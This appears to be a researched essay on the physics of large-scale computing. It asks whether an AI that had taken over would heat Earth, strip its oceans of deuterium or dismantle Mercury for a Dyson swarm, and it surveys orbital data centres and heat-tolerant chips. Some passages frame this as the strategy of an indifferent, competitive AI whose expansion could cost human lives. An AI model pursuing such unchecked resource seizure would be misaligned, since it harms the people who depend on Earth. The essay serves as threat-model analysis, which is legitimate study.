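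A thin panel radiating from both sides needs only about 0.001 square metres to shed a watt of waste heat at 300 K, but 425 square metres at 12 K. Garrett proposes making the panels from film as light as a solar sail, at 5 grams per square metre. Enough film to radiate all the power humanity now uses at 12 K would weigh about a fifth as much as Halley's comet. That is surprisingly little mass, although heavier panels carrying processors would raise it in proportion. Garrett calls his argument "a suggestion rather than a theorem" and allows that some civilisations may prefer to compute fast and hot.

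This argument for cold would give an AI that was short of energy a much stronger reason to take its fuel away from Earth than to keep Earth cool. The ideal black Earth settles at 255 K without any machines, so keeping it as cool as possible could at most double the computing per joule compared with 500 K. Moving somewhere at 10 K would multiply the computing per joule by fifty.

### Waiting for a colder universe

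An AI might get even more computation from its energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Space is filled with faint radiation left over from the early universe, now at 2.7 K, and no radiator can passively cool below that temperature. The radiation cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated that after about 1.4 trillion years it will fall to about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, a floor set by the expansion itself. A joule saved until then could in theory erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule spent today. They suggested that advanced civilisations might therefore gather resources and then aestivate, as some animals do through hot summers, which would explain why nobody has seen any such civilisations.

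They did not claim that anyone could achieve the full factor of 10³⁰. At the lowest temperatures, a machine would take an extremely long time to radiate away the heat of a single erasure. But waiting to gain even a small part of that factor would help more than any improvement in chips.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the hypothesis misidentifies the scarce resource. A computer that erases bits needs somewhere to put their entropy, and the background radiation is only one such place. An engine running on the heat that flows from a hotter body to a colder one can power the erasures and push the entropy into the colder body, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more entropy the two bodies can hold, not on the background temperature, so waiting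 for the universe to cool gains nothing.

Bennett and colleagues see no reason for a civilisation to wait yet, because today's universe is full of things at different temperatures. Waiting would make sense only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Bennett and colleagues checked with Sandberg that their summary of the original argument was fair. Their objection looks sound, because the 10³⁰ gain depends on having nowhere to put entropy except the sky.

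An AI that accepted the reply would have no reason to delay computing, but it would still have a reason to avoid computing at high temperatures. Heat radiated from a 500 K surface to a 3 K sky could have done more work first, and nobody can recover it once it has left. By Bennett and colleagues' own accounting, losing that heat wastes capacity for erasing bits.

### Speed against total

The choice between hot and cold therefore depends on what the AI is short of. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the temperature of a body that radiates into very cold space rises as the fourth root of the power it uses. A computer that doubles its power can then erase 68% more bits per second, but 16% fewer in total from a fixed store of energy. They note that a civilisation facing a deadline should spread its energy over the time it has, and so run hotter if the deadline is near.

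Suppose the machines on the ideal airless Earth work at the Landauer limit, reject heat at the surface temperature, and run on deuterium from the oceans. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, makes up about one in 6,400 of the hydrogen atoms in seawater. The oceans contain about 1.5 × 10⁴³ deuterium atoms, and complete fusion would release about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² joules per atom, or 1.6 × 10³¹ joules in all.

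| | 300 K | 500 K |
|---|---|---|
| Heat budget, W | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Least energy to erase a bit, J | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 4.8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Erasures per second | 3.9 × 10³⁷ | 3.5 × 10³⁸ |
| Years until the deuterium runs out | 4.5 million | 300,000 |
| Erasures from all the deuterium | 5.6 × 10⁵¹ | 3.3 × 10⁵¹ |

The hot planet has fifteen times the heat budget but needs 1.67 times as much energy per erasure, so it computes about nine times as fast. The cool planet gets 1.67 times as much computing from the same fuel. Wright's factor for the entropy of radiation would raise both planets' computing rates by up to a third without changing the comparison much.

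When the hot planet runs out of deuterium, it has done nine times as much computing as the cool one. The cool planet, which uses its deuterium more sparingly, doesn't catch up until about 2.7 million years after the start. An AI aiming for results within the next hundred thousand years would choose the hot planet.

Even a patient AI might burn the oceans' deuterium quickly, because it could later get its energy from the Sun. Fusing all of Earth's deuterium would release at most 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, which the Sun gives off in under twelve hours. An AI that expected to build a Dyson swarm could therefore use up the deuterium to finish the swarm sooner. The deuterium is worth saving only for an AI that is confined to Earth and willing to plan millions of years ahead.

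Patience may be reasonable. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation with no rivals and little risk of disaster would have few reasons to discount the far future, and could slow or pause its own thinking so that the wait seemed short. An AI that has just taken over a planet may be less secure, especially if it still has a rival.

Processors could instead be the scarce resource, especially in the early years. An AI with few chips and plenty of power would be far below its heat limit and would have reason to run each chip as fast as possible. Saligram and colleagues' 56% gain at 100 K would then be worthwhile even if it took an enormous amount of energy. The planet's temperature would hardly matter until the AI had built enough machines to reach the heat limit.

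### If computers could avoid erasing

Computing doesn't strictly require erasing bits, although all of this assumes that it does. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the steps backwards to clear its memory, so it never has to throw information away. Bennett helped found this field decades before his reply to Sandberg. Such a machine would avoid most of the energy use that Landauer's principle requires for erasing bits. But as Wright points out, it would still make errors, and correcting them produces entropy that it must get rid of.

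Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proved that any reversible computer in thermal contact with its surroundings produces entropy, and that the entropy per operation grows in proportion to the computer's speed. Running the same machine twice as fast therefore produces four times as much entropy each second. An AI with plenty of time could make its fuel last far longer by running slowly, which weakens the case for saving energy by staying cold.

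The case for a hot planet also weakens. The 500 K Earth in the example can shed nine times as much entropy per second as the 300 K one, but a fixed set of reversible machines would run only three times as fast there. Earley's formula also includes thermal noise, which grows with temperature and would reduce the speedup to about 1.8 times if nothing else about the machines changed.

Practical reversible chips are a long way off, and the first may need to be cold. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that uses cryogenic components to recycle the energy in a chip's signals. The design could replace a 14-watt chip with about one square centimetre of reversible logic, but a leading AI processor would need hundreds of layers of these components. An AI that could make such hardware cheaply could build more machines instead of heating the planet. By Earley's formula,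 nine times as many machines at 300 K would compute at least as fast as the original set at 500 K.

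## The case for building the computers in space

Earth's surface has a fixed area, so the planet can shed more heat only by getting hotter. In space, a builder can add more radiators instead. An AI that moved its computers off the planet could grow far beyond what a hot Earth would allow, while keeping its chips as cool as they are today.

### Earth's ceiling and the Sun's output

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this case by adding up the available energy. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he predicted that robots would build more robots and factories until natural resources stopped them. On Earth, one of the limits is heat. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and Shulman assumed that industry here could use at most about 5 or 10% of that much energy, or about a million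 watts per person. If AI ran as efficiently as the human brain, which uses 20 watts, that would power 50,000 artificial minds for every person alive.

People could generate more power by building nuclear power stations, but if they built too many, "eventually the oceans would boil," as Shulman put it. He estimated that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does. That is roughly the Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, divided by the sunlight that reaches Earth.

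Shulman suggested moving computing into space because computing produces information, which people can use wherever the computers are. This would leave Earth's heat budget for things people need nearby. He also thought governments might divide up the right to release heat, for instance by population, since heat from any one country warms the whole planet.

In this version people are still in charge, and they move their computers because they want to keep the oceans. An indifferent AI wouldn't have that reason. Shulman considers an AI takeover a serious risk, though not the most likely outcome, and thinks AIs that took over might also expand until they ran out of resources. They would go into space because of the factor of 2 billion.

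A hot Earth could do very little to close that gap. The heat budget at 500 K, 1.7 × 10¹⁸ watts, is about 4 billionths of the Sun's output. If an AI released a millionth of the Sun's output on the ideal airless Earth, the surface would settle at about 1,900 K, hot enough to melt iron. Releasing one percent would heat it to 19,000 K, more than three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, the first few hundred degrees of warming greatly increase the heat Earth can radiate, but the ground would melt long before that heat reached a noticeable share of the Sun's output.

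Physics would eventually push most of a very ambitious AI's computers into space, and some people conclude that this settles the question in favor of a Dyson swarm, whatever the AI might prefer. But the AI could grow on Earth for a long time before it had to leave, because even at 300 K the ideal Earth has room for thousands of times humanity's present energy use.

### Matching a hot Earth from orbit

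A flat black panel at 350 K, radiating from both sides, sheds about 1,700 watts per square metre. To shed as much heat as all the machines on a 500 K Earth, an AI would need about 10¹⁵ square metres of these panels, or twice the surface area of the planet. If the panels weighed one kilogram per square metre, they would total 10¹⁵ kilograms, about the mass of an asteroid 10 kilometres across. They would be 150 degrees cooler than the hot Earth's surface.

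Real radiators are heavier and work less well. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory puts their mass at 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre, including structure and some protection against punctures by dust and debris. They also absorb heat from Earth and from the rest of the spacecraft. Turyshev calculates that a spacecraft supplying one megawatt to its computers would need 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panels. The whole spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

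At that weight, matching a 500 K Earth would take up to about 10¹⁷ kilograms of spacecraft. That is a hundred times the estimate for the radiators alone, but only the mass of an asteroid about 45 kilometres across, and less than a millionth of the mass of Mercury. A hot Earth would also need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of server racks if they used its whole heat budget at today's 100 watts per kilogram, plus the power stations to run them.

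A computer in space can still get hot. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a black panel that faces the sunlight and radiates from both sides settles at about 530 K, hotter than the hot Earth. At Earth's distance it settles at about 330 K. An AI that wanted cool chips close to the Sun would have to keep them in the shade and give them large radiators of their own. On Earth, it would have less freedom to choose the temperature of its chips, because they would all share the same surroundings.

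### What orbital data centres show

Several companies are already working on small versions of this idea. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reviews their plans. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. By May 2026, Google had announced Project Suncatcher, which would put its AI chips on satellites in almost constant sunlight, and SpaceX had asked the US government for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. A Chinese project had 12 computing satellites in orbit and had run a language model on them, and the startup Starcloud had launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia chip. The largest data centres on the ground are still vastly more powerful than these demonstrations.

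These companies are interested in space because a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and because connecting a new data centre to the power grid can take years. None of them is close to Earth's heat limit, so the move into space could begin long before waste heat from computers becomes a concern.

Cost is the main obstacle. Turyshev compares an orbital data centre with the power and cooling equipment it would replace on Earth, which costs 10,000 to 40,000 dollars per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms of spacecraft per kilowatt, this leaves 250 to 1,000 dollars per kilogram for building and launching the spacecraft. Launching on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket alone now costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Turyshev expects orbital computing to make sense first for data that satellites collect themselves, or as an addition to communications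 satellites that somebody would launch anyway. General computing for users on Earth would also need cheap launches, long-lasting hardware and tasks that don't send much data back and forth.

Forethought is more optimistic, mainly because it expects Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, to make launches much cheaper. It estimates that a gigawatt of computing would cost about 37 to 43 billion dollars over five years on Earth. In orbit, it would cost 48 billion if launches cost 250 dollars per kilogram and 35 billion if they cost 100. Forethought estimates that launches now cost about 1,500 dollars per kilogram. It doubts that orbital data centres will matter much before 2030, but thinks they could account for most new computing capacity later in the 2030s, assuming that AI doesn't transform the economy before then.

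Computers in space can shed their waste heat only through radiators, and a hotter radiator can be smaller. Turyshev calculates that raising a radiator from 350 to 385 K would cut its ideal area by a factor of 1.46, because the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A smaller radiator means less mass to launch and a smaller target for debris, so he regards heat-tolerant electronics as one of the most useful improvements.

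But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, because the temperature drops at every step from the transistors through the chip's package, a metal plate and a coolant loop to the radiator. A radiator at 350 K is already at 77 °C. Forethought notes that modern AI chips slow down at about 83 to 85 °C, so it assumes much cooler radiators, at 20 to 40 °C. A radiator at 150 °C would shed five times as much heat per square metre as one at 20 °C, but today's chips could not use it without a heat pump, which Forethought thinks is not worth the trouble.

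Forethought finds that even these cool radiators would account for only 2 to 5% of the total cost, which is less than data centres on the ground spend on cooling. Computing hardware is by far the largest expense, at 25.6 billion dollars per gigawatt. It would be foolish to shorten the chips' life to save a little on radiators, especially in orbit, where nobody can replace a chip that fails. Forethought already expects about 9% of the computing capacity to fail each year.

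So engineers like hot radiators when radiation is the only way to cool a machine, but only up to the temperature their chips can stand. This doesn't mean they would heat a planet, because a hot panel on a satellite warms almost nothing around it, and if the chips need to be cooler, the designer can use a larger panel. Earth's radiating surface is hard to enlarge, so an AI that had to stay on Earth would have more reason to raise the temperature than one in orbit.

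### Taking Mercury apart

An AI that wanted much more computation than a hot Earth could support would need material for solar collectors, and Mercury has plenty of it close to the Sun. The best-known plan for using it comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about whether a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. Launching probes to those galaxies would take a lot of energy, so Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how to build a Dyson swarm by dismantling Mercury. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication, and to automate any task.

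The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would use the power to mine the planet and throw material into space, where factories would turn it into mirrors and solar collectors. The new collectors would beam power back to Mercury, so the machines could throw up more material and build more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg made these assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power.
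- A tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.
- Half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days. Most of its mass would leave in the last four years, because the power available for mining grows exponentially. The finished swarm would have enough mirrors to cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. A third of the Sun's output is about 75 million times the heat budget of a 500 K Earth.

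The schedule depends mostly on the five-year wait for collectors to be built. The mirrors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre, and with half of the material wasted, lifting enough for one square metre takes about 700 megajoules of the swarm's energy. A finished square metre would deliver that much in less than three days, and over the following years it would power the mining of material for hundreds more. An AI that could build its collectors in six months would probably finish the swarm in well under ten years. If the machines were much less efficient than Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a few more rounds of growth would make up for it.

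The biggest problem with the plan is heat. Near the end, the swarm would send a large share of the Sun's output to one small planet. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the plan, calculates that if all of the Sun's power became heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. No solid machine could work at even a twentieth of that temperature, since the most heat-resistant material the post considers melts at about 4,000 K. Most of Mercury's rock and metal melts at around 2,000 K.

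The post concludes that the miners would reach the limit after about two decades, and that the rest of the work would then take decades to millennia longer than planned. For example, if the surface could get no hotter than 2,000 K and the machines released as much heat as the energy they put into lifting, removing the whole planet would take about 850 years. This is a serious objection to the 31-year schedule, and it also means that the argument for running a planet hot applies to Mercury. An AI mining Mercury, where nobody lives, would have good reason to let the surface get as hot as its machines could stand.

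The AI may not need the whole planet, though. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors average half a millimetre of iron, and they think a film hundreds of times thinner, held up by stiff struts, could work. Asteroids are another source of material. They have weak gravity and a lot of surface for their mass, so machines could take many of them apart at once without overheating. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass and gets much weaker sunlight, but it still contains more than 20,000 times the 10¹⁷ kilograms needed to match a 500 K Earth. The heat problem is therefore a reason to doubt whether an AI could quickly use all of the Sun's output, but not whether it could quickly compute more in space than on a hot Earth.

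### While the factories are still on Earth

Someone who expects a hot Earth can accept all of this and still argue that an AI would have to start on Earth, because the existing mines, power stations and chip factories are here. Until there is a large industry in space, even an AI whose real aim was a Dyson swarm might grow fastest by building more of everything here and letting the planet heat up. An AI in a hurry might even begin by burning more coal, oil and gas, because the equipment for using them already exists.

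The length of this period would depend first on Earth's head start. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, while Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of panels would deliver only about 3 gigawatts. Industry on Earth therefore needs about 16 doublings to reach the 500 K heat budget, and industry in space needs about 29 to reach the same power. If both double at the same speed, industry in space would get there 13 doublings later.

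Estimates of the doubling time vary enormously. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that solar power could perhaps double in a month once AI had improved the technology, which would make the delay 13 months. If doubling took a year, the delay would be 13 years. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a much more cautious design from 1980, a 500-tonne space probe that would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly. If that were the best an AI could do, Earth would stay ahead for more than 6,000 years.

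Industry might grow faster in space than on Earth, because space has more sunlight and room. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule amounts to about 55 doublings in 31 years, or one every seven months. At that average pace, the swarm would have as much power as a 500 K Earth after about 16 years. An industry on Earth that doubled every year would reach the 500 K heat budget at about the same time. Four years later, the swarm would have more than a hundred times as much power, so a planet's heat budget would hardly matter to the AI.

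Even in this case, people might not survive the wait. After ten yearly doublings, industry on Earth would already have warmed the planet by about 11 degrees, and it would still be much larger than the industry in space. Growth in space does nothing by itself to cool Earth, so the AI would have to stop expanding here several years before the swarm caught up. (A finished swarm might later freeze the planet instead, if the AI left no gap for Earth's sunlight.)

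The AI could shorten the delay by launching more from Earth early on. Putting 20 terawatts of computing into space would cancel Earth's head start completely, but at Turyshev's 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, it would take about a billion tonnes of spacecraft. That is nearly seven million Starship loads, and present US approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year. Energy is much less of a problem. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, so if the launch system were 10% efficient, launching a billion tonnes would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. An industry a thousand times larger than today's would use that much in nine hours, so the AI wouldn't need to make Earth any hotter to power the launches.

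This works only if the machines in space can make more of themselves out of what they find there. If they can't, the AI has to lift everything from Earth, and heating the planet becomes much more useful. Suppose it wanted to launch 10¹⁷ kilograms, enough to match the hot Earth, and used a tenth of its power for launches that were 10% efficient. This would take about 180 years with the heat budget of the ideal Earth at 300 K, but 12 years at 500 K.

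Chips would probably be the hardest part to make in space. A factory on an asteroid could produce mirrors and metal frames long before it could produce processors, which need very pure materials and some of the most complicated machines ever built. For a while, an AI might get its solar panels and radiators from asteroids and its chips from Earth. Chips are light compared with the rest of a spacecraft, so launching them would take fairly little fuel, and the factories that make them wouldn't have to cover the planet. This would keep some industry on Earth without giving the AI much reason to heat the planet's surface.

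Competition could make the AI less patient. Shulman pointed out that machines that double in number every month would multiply about 4,000-fold in a year, so a country with a one-year lead might claim all the asteroids before anyone else arrived. An AI with a rival would have the same reason to hurry, even if that meant a hotter Earth.

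## How hot electronics can run

An AI that kept its industry on Earth could use a hot planet's larger heat budget only if its machines could work at high temperatures. A 500 K surface is at 227 °C, and the processors in today's AI servers slow down before they reach 100 °C. Engineers have built electronics that tolerate far more heat. One chip ran for more than a year at 500 °C, but it had only 195 transistors.

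### What today's chips can stand

NVIDIA qualifies the H100, one of its AI processors, for an average of 87 °C in the processor and up to 95 °C in the memory stacked beside it. The card halves its clock speed at two degrees above its operating limit and shuts down at five degrees above. *Space-CIM* (2026), which models AI chips for spacecraft, uses limits of 95 °C for the processor and 85 °C for the memory. The two memory limits may differ because they assume different rates of rewriting data. The memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks faster in the heat, so standard memory chips have to rewrite their data twice as often above 85 °C.

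Data-centre operators usually stay well below these limits. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites measurements of about 50 to 72 °C on air-cooled AI processors in use. But the margin can be thin. Dell's support notice *PowerEdge* warns that one server may slow down when the air around it exceeds 28 °C, because its processors can then reach 85 °C under full load.

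Desktop and laptop processors typically slow themselves down at 95 to 105 °C. Car computers routinely face peaks of 125 °C, according to *USC Scientists Build a Memory Chip That Survives Temperatures Hotter Than Lava* (Gruet, 2026). The strictest grade of the car industry's standard requires chips to work in surroundings at 150 °C, so their junctions must withstand somewhat higher temperatures. *Transistors That Can Take On 600°C* (Wanjek, 2026) gives the maximum rated junction temperature of most commercial transistors as roughly 150 to 200 °C.

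Sources disagree about how hot silicon electronics can run. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *High-temperature operation of III-nitride high-electron-mobility transistors*, say that silicon typically becomes unsuitable above 125 °C. *Complementary junction field-effect transistor logic gate operational at 300°C* (2021) puts the limit for conventional silicon logic at 200 °C. DARPA's *THERMAL*, a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, puts it at 250 °C. The spread is understandable because a silicon chip leaks more and more current as it warms, and its limit depends on how much leakage the user will accept.

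A layer of glass beneath the transistors blocks much of this leakage. Liu and colleagues put the limit for such silicon-on-insulator chips at about 300 °C. *12-bit Delta-Sigma ADC operating at a temperature of up to 250C* (2025) describes a signal converter made with a standard silicon-on-insulator process with 0.18-micrometre features, which were state of the art for processors around 2000. Honeywell has long sold chips of this type for oil wells and rates them to run for five years at 225 °C, almost the surface temperature of a 500 K Earth. Some silicon chips could therefore work on such a planet, but not the kind used in AI servers.

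### How warm the coolant can be

Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 generation of AI servers, accepts liquid coolant at up to 45 °C and discharges it at about 55 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The previous generation, Blackwell, takes water at 30 to 35 °C, according to Manish AI's *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling*. For air-cooled equipment, industry guidelines recommend keeping the incoming air below 27 °C.

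NVIDIA raised the coolant temperature to save on refrigeration. If the air outside is cooler than the coolant, large outdoor coils can remove the heat without a chiller. NVIDIA says this works for most of the year in many climates, though hot places may need chillers on some days. If the outdoor air averaged 50 °C, Rubin servers would need chillers most of the time.

If Rubin's processors have a limit near the H100's 87 °C, they can be about 30 to 40 degrees hotter than the coolant. The same gap on a hotter Earth, with coolant at the temperature of the surface, would give these junction temperatures:

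| Surface | Junctions | Existing chips that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| 350 K (77 °C) | 107–117 °C | Automotive |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 157–167 °C | The hottest-rated commercial transistors |
| 500 K (227 °C) | 257–267 °C | Silicon-on-insulator, silicon carbide, gallium nitride |

A designer could narrow the gap by running each chip at lower power or by spreading its circuits over a larger area. An AI would then need more chips for the same work, but it wouldn't need electronics that survive 500 °C.

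### Why heat stops a chip

Current in a semiconductor consists of moving electrons and holes, the vacancies that missing electrons leave behind. Chip makers control how many of these charge carriers each region has by doping it, which means adding traces of other elements. Heat also creates carriers, by shaking electrons loose from the crystal's bonds. Their number rises roughly as

n = C T^(3/2) exp(−E/2kT)

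where C depends on the material, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts. At 300 K, heat gives silicon about 10¹⁰ free electrons per cubic centimetre. At 500 K it gives about 3 × 10¹⁴, some thirty thousand times as many.

The doped regions of a modern logic transistor hold 10¹⁷ or more carriers per cubic centimetre, so doping still supplies most of their carriers at 500 K. In the most lightly doped regions of some chips, doping no longer dominates at that temperature, so those regions stop behaving as designed and current can flow where the designer meant to block it. Well below 500 K, leakage across the boundaries between regions is already growing at least as fast as the number of heat-generated carriers. A wider band gap raises the temperature at which both problems appear. Gallium nitride has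 a gap of 3.4 electronvolts and silicon carbide about 3.3, and silicon carbide at 500 °C has about as many heat-generated carriers as silicon at room temperature.

Heat also wears out a chip's wiring. The electrons in a wire collide with its metal atoms and push some of them along. Where atoms leave faster than others arrive, a gap opens and eventually cuts the wire, and where they pile up they can cause a short circuit. James Black, an engineer at Motorola, described this process, electromigration, with an equation for the median time to failure:

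t = A J⁻ⁿ exp(Eₐ/kT)

J is the current per unit of the wire's cross-section, n is usually between 1 and 2, and A depends on the wire. The activation energy Eₐ is the energy barrier an atom must cross to move to a new place. The exponential reflects the fact that a larger share of the atoms have enough energy to cross this barrier in a hotter wire. Svante Arrhenius used the same exponential for chemical reaction rates.

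Suppose a chip lasts ten years with its junctions at 85 °C (358 K), and its main failure mechanism has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics. At the same current, raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ divides its life by

exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

At 125 °C the factor is about 10, so the chip lasts one year. At 500 K it is about 630, and the chip lasts six days. The lifetime depends strongly on the activation energy. At 500 K, the chip would last about five weeks with an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, and less than a day with 0.9.

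Black's equation also implies that a designer could recover the lost lifetime by lowering the current density. If n is 2, cutting it to a twenty-fifth makes up for the factor of 630. The wires could be much thicker or carry much less current, though the chip would then be somewhat less dense or slower. Tungsten and other metals with more tightly bound atoms would help too. And an AI whose industry doubled every year might not need its chips to last ten years, because most of them would always be new.

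The insulation inside a transistor also wears out. In an ordinary transistor, a film a few atoms thick separates the gate, which switches the current, from the channel that carries it. Voltage and heat gradually create defects in this film until enough line up to let current through. Silicon carbide transistors with the same structure often need about 15 volts, which strains the film further. *Complementary junction field-effect transistor logic gate operational at 300°C* describes the film's reliability at high temperatures as a serious concern because of this strain.

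The packaging may fail before the chip does. The usual lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, so it would be liquid on a 500 K (227 °C) Earth. Today's circuit boards soften at roughly 130 to 180 °C. Even below those temperatures, chip, solder and board expand by different amounts each time they warm up, and the joints slowly crack. *ETCInfer* (2026), a study of how to schedule AI work to limit heat, lists this fatigue and electromigration among the risks of running processors hot for long periods. Ceramic boards and gold or platinum connections avoid most of these problems, but they are expensive.

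### Electronics that have run far hotter

NASA's Glenn Research Center has run the longest tests at very high temperatures. Its engineers build silicon carbide circuits without the fragile gate film. They use junction field-effect transistors (JFETs), in which the gate is made of oppositely doped material in direct contact with the channel. A voltage on the gate removes carriers from the nearby part of the channel, which cuts off the current. The wires are tantalum silicide, and the packages are ceramic with platinum and gold conductors.

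*Progressing -190 °C to +500 °C Durable SiC JFET ICs* (Neudeck, Spry and colleagues, 2020) reports that a memory chip with 195 silicon carbide transistors still worked fully on its 421st day in an oven at 500 °C. Other chips spent 60 days without failing, uncooled and unprotected, in a chamber that reproduced conditions on the surface of Venus, with corrosive gas at 460 °C and about 90 times Earth's air pressure. A simple test circuit worked at 961 °C, and NASA has run silicon carbide circuits in air at 800 °C for more than an hour.

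These results are remarkable, but each of the long tests covered fewer than ten chips, too few to estimate a failure rate. Neudeck and colleagues found that cracking in the insulating layers around the wires was the main limit on the chips' life. When the team changed the wiring process to reduce the cracking and allow larger chips, the cracking got worse. *Upscaling of 500 °C Durable SiC JFET-R Integrated Circuits* (Neudeck, Spry and colleagues, 2021) reports that chips of the new generation had about 1,000 transistors each. But by the time of the 2020 paper, none had reached 1,000 hours at 500 °C without a malfunction. One memory chip worked perfectly at first but began to give wrong data after about 200 hours. The following generation was to have nearly 3,000 transistors per chip.

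According to *Materials for High Temperature Digital Electronics* (2024), silicon carbide is the only material in which complex circuits have stayed stable at high temperature for up to a year. Its main rival, gallium nitride, is faster but less durable. In 2025 a group at the University of Illinois reported a gallium nitride transistor that worked at 800 °C and carried 770 times as much current when on as when off (O'Boyle, 2025, *Record-setting gallium nitride transistor operates at 800 degrees Celsius*). That was the best result for gallium nitride at this temperature, but a transistor in an ordinary processor has an on-to-off ratio of a hundred thousand or more.

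Liu and colleagues found that single gallium nitride transistors had worked at up to 1,000 °C, but that nobody had run one above 400 to 500 °C for more than about 1,000 hours. The gate metal is often a weak point. Most groups use nickel and gold, which start to mix at 325 °C. By 500 °C air gaps have opened near the gate, and by 800 °C half the metal can be gone. Transistors with tungsten gates do better, and were still structurally sound after ten days in Venus-like conditions. Lower-temperature results matter more for a 500 K Earth. Researchers have already run gallium nitride memory cells and an arithmetic unit at up to 300 °C, which is hotter than the junctions in the table above.

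Computers also need memory that keeps its data at high temperatures. Pradhan (2023), in *Scalable and Stable Ferroelectric Non-Volatile Memory at > 500 °C*, reported a device that worked at up to 600 °C. It stores a bit as the direction of the electric polarisation in a film of aluminium scandium nitride, and runs on less than 15 volts, which suits silicon carbide logic. *Al0.68Sc0.32N/SiC based metal-ferroelectric-semiconductor capacitors operating up to 1000 °C* (2024) describes related storage capacitors that worked at up to 1,000 °C.

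In March 2026 a team at the University of Southern California reported a memory device that held its data for more than 50 hours at 700 °C, the highest temperature the team's test equipment could reach. According to Gruet, the device switched in tens of nanoseconds at only 1.5 volts and survived over a billion switching cycles. It consists of tungsten, a ceramic and a sheet of graphene. In similar devices, metal atoms drift through the ceramic until they short-circuit the device, but here the tungsten atoms move away again because they do not stick to the graphene.

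Large arrays of these devices could also do matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, because each device multiplies a voltage by its conductance and the resulting currents add up in the wires. This ability makes the result more relevant to a hot AI than most experiments of this kind. But the devices were handmade, and a complete computer would also need logic circuits that work at the same temperature.

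The newest progress on logic comes from Kyoto University in Japan. Its *A transistor that operates at 600°C* (August 2026) announced a silicon carbide JFET that has its gate underneath the channel and leaked almost as little current as the material theoretically allows. A month later, the team had made n-type and p-type versions, which carry current as electrons and holes respectively, on a six-inch wafer in a commercial factory. Their switching voltage varied by less than 0.07 volts across the central part of the wafer, according to Wanjek. That uniformity is important for large circuits, but the team has not yet built any on the wafer. The researchers also still have to measure the transistor's long-term stability, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

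### How far hot chips lag behind AI chips

NASA's 3,000-transistor chips measure 5 by 5 millimetres, so they have about 120 transistors per square millimetre. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest research chip fits nearly 100 billion transistors into an area the size of a fingernail. If that area is about 150 square millimetres, IBM's chip is more than five million times as dense as NASA's. The processors in today's AI servers are several times less dense than IBM's chip, but still about a million times as dense as NASA's.

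The gap in speed is smaller. In *Design and Simulation of Improved Future Generation 4H-SiC JFET-R Integrated Circuits*, Neudeck, Adams and colleagues simulated two coming generations of NASA's chips at 500 °C. A loop of three logic gates, each feeding the next, would oscillate 990,000 times a second in the earlier generation and 270,000 times in the later one. A signal goes around the loop twice per oscillation, so each gate takes about 170 nanoseconds in the earlier generation and 620 in the later one, compared with roughly 0.01 nanoseconds in a modern processor. The later generation is slower because its designers cut each gate's power by a factor of twelve to pack more gates together without overheating the chip.

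Even then, such a gate would use up to 7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules in the time it takes to switch, about three million times the switching energy of the modern gate in the earlier example. An AI that had to compute with these chips would not benefit from a heat budget fifteen times as large.

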